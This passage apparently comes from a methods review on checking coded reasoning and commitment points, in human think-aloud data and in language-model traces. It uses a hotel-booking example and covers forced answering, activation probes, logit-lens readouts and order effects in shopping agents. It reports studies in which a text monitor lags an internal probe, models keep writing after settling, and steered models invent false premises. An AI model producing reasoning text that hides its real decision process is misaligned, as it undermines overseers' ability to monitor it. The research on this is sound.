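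The students described their procedures after making these choices, so this was not quite a test on new choices. Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) come closer to such a test in *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, where they had free-text decision rules coded and then tested the rules on later decisions.

A procedure can predict choices well without describing the search accurately. In two thirds of the trials in the first Lausanne experiment, students looked up at least one more fact about a phone after their own procedure should have eliminated it. Perhaps they wanted an overview first, or worked out the procedure only when asked for it. Coded sequences are therefore better checked against the log, even though predicting choices is the harder test of a coded rule.

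Prediction can also show whether the text adds information that the choices lack. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, using transcripts from 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. For each person, a language model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, wrote small programs that might explain the choices, was given the results of the best one so far, and tried to improve on it. In one condition it received only the person's choices, and in the other it also received the transcripts. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices left out of the prompt.

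The text improved the average fit to those ten choices (p = 0.001). Fit improved for 43 of the 72 people (59.7 percent), but this count alone could be due to chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the size of the improvements. The text also changed which family of programs came out best for 50 people (69.4 percent). The most common shift was from programs that compare the options' values directly to programs that first combine each option's gains, losses and probabilities into one value.

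Xie and colleagues conclude that transcripts can reveal mechanisms that cannot be recovered from choices alone. That is a strong conclusion for this design, because the ten choices also guided the search for better programs and so were not a fresh test. The paper doesn't report how often two searches without transcripts end in different families. If that happens often, the 69.4 percent is little evidence of an effect of the text. A useful control would give the model another person's transcripts. If these helped as much, the benefit would come from general hints about how people discuss gambles.

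The study also has no coding step, since the model took the raw transcripts as input. It supports the idea that think-aloud text contains information about choices, but it can't show that a codebook extracts that information correctly.

### Rearranging the menu

Several accounts of a search can fit equally well when there is only one menu. Someone who stopped at the Cedar may have been satisfied with it, or may have planned to look at three hotels. Moving the Cedar to the top of the menu distinguishes the two accounts. The table shows which hotels a person who works down the menu would examine before choosing.

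| Account | Original menu | Cedar moved to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing by the standard in S1 | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Cedar |
| A plan to look at three hotels | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Cedar, Alder, Birch |
| Maximising | all six | all six |

All three people could book the Cedar from both menus, so the final choice might not change. If the reasoner is a satisficer and the coding is right, the commitment point should move from after the third hotel to after the first.

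The researcher should also swap the Alder and the Birch in another version. Neither meets the standard, so the coded sequence should change while the number of hotels before the commitment stays the same. This control exposes a coder who reports a change in that number whenever the menu changes. Each person should see only one menu, because someone who has already booked the Cedar will remember it. A language model can do the task many times with each menu, starting afresh each time.

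Recent experiments with models have changed the order of options, but none of those described here tests whether a coded commitment point moves with it. Xiao and Yu come close, measuring how order affects the models' answers. Their models answered questions with a limit of three tool calls. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong one ahead of the right one raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, and the effect was detectable in nine of the ten models. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect in only one, though that task also differed in other ways.

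Early stopping explains only some of these errors. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the correct document and in 43 percent of the 142 where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them. MiniMax had usually looked further and then relied on the wrong source, but a coder who saw only the order effect might call both models satisficers. Some models often declined to choose (GLM-5 did so in 89 percent of trials), so a study of commitment would have to count those runs separately.

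*CAVEAT* tested how prominence affects shopping agents. When the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top, agents visited it in all 60 runs instead of 45, and bought it in 48 instead of none. Satisficing with a fixed standard does not explain this well. If the product met the standard, agents should have bought it in at least some of the 45 runs where they visited it in its normal position. If it fell short, they should have rejected it in the sponsored slot too. The agents may have compared products in one condition and stopped early in the other, or the new slot may have made the product look better. Position and sponsorship changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

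Another *CAVEAT* experiment changed the order of two equally important wishes in the user's request, such as low weight and long battery life. Agents bought the inspected product that was best on the first wish in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In their written reasons, they stated that the user cared more about whichever wish came first. In this case the stated reasons and the purchases changed together, which a valid coding of evaluations requires.

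Order effects can favour the first option or a later one. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models, all now older ones. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was biased against it by 35. When the products were matched, 13 models were sensitive to order and typically preferred the one they had viewed second, whereas a satisficer should take the first of two equally acceptable products.

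A model may also search in a different order from the menu. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave models problems with several correct solutions and tested whether they behaved as if they filled in the parts in a fixed order and reported the first solution that worked. In cases where going through the parts by name predicted a different solution from the paper's main alternative, name order was right only 19 to 25 percent of the time, about as often as a random pick. Moving the Cedar to the top may have no effect on a satisficer that doesn't read down the menu, so the researcher should first use a log to find out what order the agent follows.

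With a model, researchers can change the reasoning as well as the menu. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied agents that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a version in which the lock status was reversed, the agent moved different files. Editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the action apparently followed the conclusions and the plan. By analogy, changing the Cedar's price to €130 in S4 might not affect the booking if the conclusion in S11 is still "the Cedar works". The swap is good evidence that reasoning text can steer an action, but it can't show whether the text mentions every option the model considered.

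### Whether thinking aloud changes the search

An extracted search sequence could pass all these checks even if the person searched that way only because they were talking. Someone who has to explain a choice may look at more hotels, or stop at the first one that is easy to justify. The evidence for such effects is mixed. Carroll and Payne (1977) compared people who thought aloud about parole decisions with people who worked in silence, and found no reliable difference in what they decided, how long they took or what information they asked for. Fidler (1983) found that people who thought aloud decided more slowly but with no reliable difference in outcome. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) concluded that thinking aloud can change how accurately people perform a task, and found that it slowed people down in the Game of 24.

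The best answer to the objection is to include a group that works silently while its actions are logged. If both groups open the same number of hotels in a similar order and stop at similar ones, talking probably did not change the search much. Comparing only the bookings would be weaker, since people can book the same hotel after different searches. Xie and colleagues report no silent group. Its absence doesn't explain the difference between their two conditions, because both used the same people's choices, but their programs may describe how people choose between gambles when they have to talk about it.

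Language models have no equivalent of the silent group, because removing a model's reasoning removes part of the computation that leads to its action. In the file-moving task, when a file's lock had changed since the start, Qwen3-8B without reasoning tended to act on the old state. It moved the now-locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. Comparing a model with and without reasoning therefore measures what the reasoning contributes to the model's action, not whether writing it down disturbed a search that would have happened anyway.

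### When a check fails

A mismatch can come from the coder, the trace, the log or the theory behind the prediction. The text often shows which to check first.

| Mismatch | What the text contains | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The log has the Dogwood, the codes do not | S7 gives its price and rating | the coder |
| The log has the Fir, the codes do not | nothing about the Fir | the trace |
| The codes have the Elm, the log does not | only the remark about breakfast | the coder or the codebook |
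| The codes have the Elm, the log does not | "The Elm is €150" | the trace or the log |
| The Cedar moves to the top, but the commitment comes no earlier | a firm choice after four hotels | the theory, if the log also has four hotels |

In the fourth case, the reasoner may have seen the price in the list of results, or the model may have made it up. Checking whether the Elm costs €150 helps to tell which. A correct price that is hard to guess must have come from some source. An incorrect price could have been made up or misread.

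The last case is the hardest to interpret. If the log also shows four hotels before the booking, the coder was probably right and the reasoner was not a satisficer by that standard. If the log shows only the Cedar, the coder may have counted hotels that the reasoner merely named, or the reasoner may have discussed hotels from memory. A second coder who reads the trace without knowing the prediction can help tell these explanations apart.

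If recall against the log is high for one model and low for another, and rereading the traces finds no missed mentions, the model with low recall probably writes down less of its search. Better coding can't fix that, so a comparison of how many options the two models consider should use the logs.

A coder can also make errors and still pass the check. One who doesn't understand the traces but assumes that everyone reads down the menu will match many logs, and will even report the expected shift when the Cedar moves to the top. Shuffled menus reveal this assumption only if the coder cannot see the order in which the hotels appeared.

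## Checking commitment points against forced answers and internal readouts

A researcher can cut a language model's trace after any sentence and run the model again from that text. The researcher can then find where the answer stops changing and compare that place with the coded commitment point. This isn't possible with a person, because someone who has booked the Cedar can't return to S5 and choose again without knowing what came next.

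### Forcing an answer after every sentence

In *forced answering*, the researcher interrupts the model's reasoning and makes it answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applies this to finished reasoning traces, which the researchers divide into sentences. They give the model the question, the first i sentences, the marker that ends the reasoning, and a prewritten beginning of the answer that stops where the choice belongs. For a multiple-choice question, the model only has to supply a letter. The researchers record its most probable letter as A_i.

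They do this at every step from A_0, before any reasoning, to A_n, after the last sentence. The resulting list is the *answer trajectory*. The *last-switch index* is the last position where the next answer is different:

t* = max { i : A_i ≠ A_{i+1} }

If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention. Otherwise, the forced answer matches the final answer from sentence t* + 1 onwards. This applies the last-stretch rule to forced answers instead of stated preferences.

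Suppose a model wrote the hotel trace, and forced answering gave the results in the second column. The numbers are invented, like the trace.

| Trace cut after | Forced answer | Smoothed answer (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| start to S3 | Dogwood | Dogwood |
| S4, S5 | Cedar | Dogwood |
| S6 to S9 | Cedar | Cedar |
| S10 | Dogwood | Cedar |
| S11, S12 | Cedar | Cedar |

The answer switches three times, the last time between S10 and S11. So t* is 10, and the answer stays on the Cedar only from S11. A single flip after "Wait, is the Cedar refundable?" moves the commitment point seven sentences later.

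Such brief flips are common. Qwen3-4B averaged two per trace on multiple-choice questions, counting any departure of up to three sentences after which the old answer returned. The paper removes them with a *hold-for-k* rule, which accepts a new answer only when it has appeared k times in a row:

Ã_i = A_i if A_i = A_{i−1} = … = A_{i−k+1}; otherwise Ã_i = Ã_{i−1}.

With k = 3, the rule detects the switch to the Cedar at S6 and ignores the flip at S10. It needs no later text, so it can run while a model is still reasoning, but it detects every switch k − 1 sentences late. Once the trace is finished, the researcher can date the switch to S4, where the run starts.

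The same forced answers can therefore place the choice at S4, S6 or S11. A coder who marked S11 under the settlement rule would match the raw trajectory exactly but be seven sentences late by the smoothed and backdated one. The probabilities behind the answer at S10 are worth checking before smoothing. If the Dogwood was far ahead, the question about refunds did reopen the choice and smoothing would hide that, but if the two hotels were almost tied, the flip was probably noise.

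### How often the answer changes

The paper reports that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. The smoothed results vary widely by task.

| Task | Traces | Answer changed at least once | Tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 33.0% | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 500 | 76.5% | 1,193 |
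| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 37.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 1.2% | 856 |

The 760 figure is close to the plain average of the last column. Without smoothing, that average would be about 550. The paper's percentages imply that these token counts cover only traces with a switch, so the value for choosing a tool comes from about 12 traces but makes up a quarter of the average.

Models tend to decide early when choosing a tool, but not when solving numeric problems. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it had reasoned at all lowered its accuracy by about 15 percent on multiple-choice questions and 60 percent on numeric ones. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also found differences between models: gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached its final answer after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent. A coded commitment point near the end of the trace may therefore be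 far too late for one model and only moderately late for another.

A model's forced answer may stay the same throughout a trace even if the model didn't reason its way to it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2 percent, yet the forced answer never changed in 39 percent of traces. Some of that stability could be habit. If a model picks option A whenever it doesn't know the answer, its forced answer won't change on questions where it later works out that the answer is A. Shuffling the options tests for this, because a model answering from habit will keep choosing the same letter instead of following the same answer to its new letter.

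### Comparing a reader, a forced answer and a probe

Forced answering shows what the model would answer if stopped, but not what a reader could have known from the text by then. *Reasoning Theater* compares forced answering with reading the text and with using a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). All three methods try to predict the model's final answer from the same part of the trace.

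The reader is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper calls a monitor. Its instructions resemble a codebook for prefix coding. They tell it not to solve the question or treat a mention of an option as support for it. It should look for phrases such as "this is the best option" and reply "N/A" if the text shows no direction. Because the monitor looks for leanings, it would probably name the Cedar at S5. A coder using the settlement rule would wait until S11 and lag further behind the probe.

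The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains hard science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together.

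To measure this, the researchers split the trace into twenty equal parts, compared how fast each method's accuracy rose in each part, and averaged the differences.

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These values are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean that the text was misleading in 41.7 percent of cases. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero, so the accuracy curves are also needed. For DeepSeek-R1, they support the same conclusion. GPT-OSS still had a clear gap on the science questions, so task difficulty is not the whole explanation.

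The result also depends on the probe. The researchers' probe pools activations from the whole text so far, and its accuracy on recall questions was 88 percent, averaged over all positions. A simpler linear probe that used one position at a time was 32 percent accurate, barely above guessing. A researcher who used only the simpler probe might have concluded that the answer formed late.

The researchers also had the monitor mark backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern. So a trace with many uses of "wait" and "actually" is more likely to come from a question on which the model was also internally uncertain.

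This holds for whole questions but not reliably for single steps. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. On science questions the relationship disappeared, and for GPT-OSS the order of events was different. Changing the window or the threshold for a large shift also changed the results. For the hotel trace, the "Wait" in S10 would be some evidence that the choice was difficult, but it couldn't show that the preference changed there.

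### Matching internal and written arrival

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the mismatch between internal commitment and the written answer at each step, in nine models on seven benchmarks. They used a *logit lens*, which converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, and counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They counted the written answer as having arrived once the correct answer, or a variant of it, had appeared in the text so far. The two labels matched on 61.9 percent of steps on average.

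A coder working from the written text can easily mislabel a mention as a commitment. Suppose the Cedar is the correct answer and its probability is above 0.3 from S5 onwards.

| How the written side is marked | Counts as arrived from | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | S4 | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| String matching, if S1 had also listed the menu | S1 | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Settlement rule | S11 | 6 of 12 (50%) |

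The model's internal state is the same in every row. String matching marks S4 because the word "Cedar" appears there. Copying out the menu would lower the score without changing the choice.

Tracking only the correct answer causes a different problem. If the correct answer were the Fir, the word "Fir" would never appear, and its probability would presumably stay low. The two labels would match on all 12 steps, but the measure would not show when the model settled on the Cedar. *Drop the Act* (2026) has a similar limitation, since it dates commitment to the first forced answer that is correct. A single lucky guess therefore counts as commitment, and a model that never gives the correct answer counts as uncommitted.

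A model can also settle on a wrong answer early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looked only at errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. At five points in each trace, the researchers scored every option and noted when the wrong one moved into first place and stayed there. In 33.8 percent of errors, this had happened by the midpoint. The model's own final answer is the better reference for checking commitment points, as in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*.

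Li and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 and found that average agreement changed by less than 0.003, so their choice of 0.3 hardly matters. The written label was the same in all those runs, however, so these runs didn't test the string matching. A second readout, Patchscopes, agreed with the logit lens on about 75 percent of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens didn't. They conclude that true alignment is at least as high as reported. That would follow if the missed cases came after the answer had appeared in the text, but if they came before, the true gap is larger.

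One of the paper's examples shows the readout lagging behind the reasoning. When Qwen2.5-14B uses a standard inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, the readout still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.00. In the next step the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability jumps to 1.00. The logit lens may have detected that the model was about to write "16", not that it had solved the problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

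The paper also reports that 58 percent of mismatches were "confabulated steps", where the model had settled on an answer and kept writing. The label requires only that the text and the internal probability disagree and that the probability barely moves. It would also include the opposite situation, where the text has mentioned the correct answer but the internal probability stays low. In a check of 1,704 such steps, the average probability was 0.85, which fits the paper's interpretation, but the full data contained about 100,000 of them.

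Agreement on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, was 0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.19 for the 14B version and 0.90 for the 32B version. It's hard to see why the 14B model would reason so differently from the other two, and a difference in how it writes its answers seems at least as likely. The 61.9 percent is evidence that internal and written arrival often don't coincide under these definitions, but it is a poor estimate of how far a human coder's commitment point would be from the model's. Estimating that distance would require repeating the study with coded commitment points and the model's own final answers.

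### A leaning or a decision

If a probe predicts the Cedar before S1, the model may have already decided and the rest may be explanation, or it may only have a leaning that the reasoning could still overturn. After all, a friend who knows someone's taste may correctly predict which hotel that person will book before the person has seen the options.

*Reasoning Theater* contains an example of a leaning. DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was option B from the start, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model noticed that B would be right only in Python 2, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the trace at step 37 would have made the leaning look like a confident decision.

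The arithmetic models in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* show the same pattern. They mostly committed near the end of their reasoning. Their accuracy was high when they had to answer straight after the question, but lower when they had to answer partway through the reasoning. The paper concludes that a diagnostic test could detect information about the answer, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had settled on an answer.

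The best evidence that models decide early comes from changing their activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, which changed the answer in over half of cases, significantly more than shifts in unrelated directions. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes invented false premises for it, or stated true ones and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

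This shows that the state before the first sentence can influence both the answer and the argument for it. It doesn't show that the choice was already final, because a push can also change the outcome when someone is only leaning toward an option. If someone slightly prefers the Cedar but hears praise for the Dogwood before starting to compare, they may book the Dogwood and find reasons for it.

Forced answering has its own weakness, because the model has to answer at a point where it would normally have kept reasoning, and it may just repeat whatever it wrote last. In numeric problems, Qwen3-4B switched answers about seven times per trace before smoothing and fewer than two times after, and some of the extra switches may have been intermediate results. *Reasoning Theater* found that for two smaller DeepSeek models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in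 the second half of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the models relied too heavily on the calculation they were in the middle of.

A probe may pick up a tendency the model would have abandoned, and a forced answer may be a product of the interruption. Because the two methods can fail in different ways, their agreement on the same option from the same sentence onwards is much better evidence of commitment than either result alone, though a leaning could still produce it.

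Reasoning that continues after the answer is stable is not necessarily pretence. In their summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers write that they don't use "performative" to mean deceptive, and that a confident model may be right to continue if accuracy is all that matters. For example, a reasoner who is 90 percent sure of the Cedar still has a good reason to ask about refunds.

### What a coder can claim

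A coder who marks S11 under the settlement rule is recording where the text states a commitment, and no measurement inside the model can show that record to be wrong. Claims about when the model made the choice need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The text settles on the Cedar at S11. | A coded trace and a stated rule |
| If stopped at any point from S4 on, the model would have booked the Cedar. | Forced answers after every sentence |
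| The booking was predictable before S1. | A probe tested on traces it was not trained on |
| The text after S4 made no difference to the booking. | Runs in which that text is missing or altered |

The last claim comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that a model had already decided. Li and colleagues tested a version of it by replacing single confabulated steps with text from other traces. Final accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. But on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, replacing confabulated steps lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Steps that look like padding can therefore matter on some tasks, and replacing one step doesn't show what would happen without all of them.

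A study that has both coded commitment points and forced answers should report the signed distance between them for each trace, so that early and late codes don't cancel out unnoticed. Traces with no switch belong in a separate group, because their forced answer was the same before the reasoning started and the trajectory doesn't show how much earlier it formed.

### When the model is out of reach

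Probes and the logit lens require the model's activations, which companies often keep private. Forced answering only requires a way to supply the beginning of the model's reasoning and have the model continue it. If that isn't possible, a researcher could paste S1 to S5 into a new request and ask which hotel the writer will choose. The model would then be interpreting the text as a reader, like the monitor, so its answer would not be a forced answer.

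A cruder check is to run the task many times with reasoning on and many times with it off, if the service allows turning it off. If the model books the Cedar in 19 of 20 runs either way, the reasoning probably rarely changes the booking. The comparison is little evidence about any single trace, and it can't locate a commitment point. Rearranging the menu is another check that doesn't require access to the model's internals.

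If a researcher has saved traces from a model that is no longer available, forcing answers from a newer version shows only what the newer version would do with the text. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which deliberately gives traces written by one version of a model to others, treats the version that wrote the reasoning and the version that answers as separate variables.

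A coder can record much less from a summary of the trace than from the full trace. The whole hotel trace might become "I compared several hotels and chose the Cedar because it met the price and rating limits." From this, a coder can record the Cedar, the two attributes and the final choice. The summary omits the leaning in S5, the Dogwood and the question about refunds, and its order may be the summariser's own. If the summary is accurate, the model considered at least the options it mentions, but it may also have considered others. The coder should leave the commitment point and the returns blank, and keep summaries out of any comparison with full traces, since a model would appear to have searched less just because its text was shorter.
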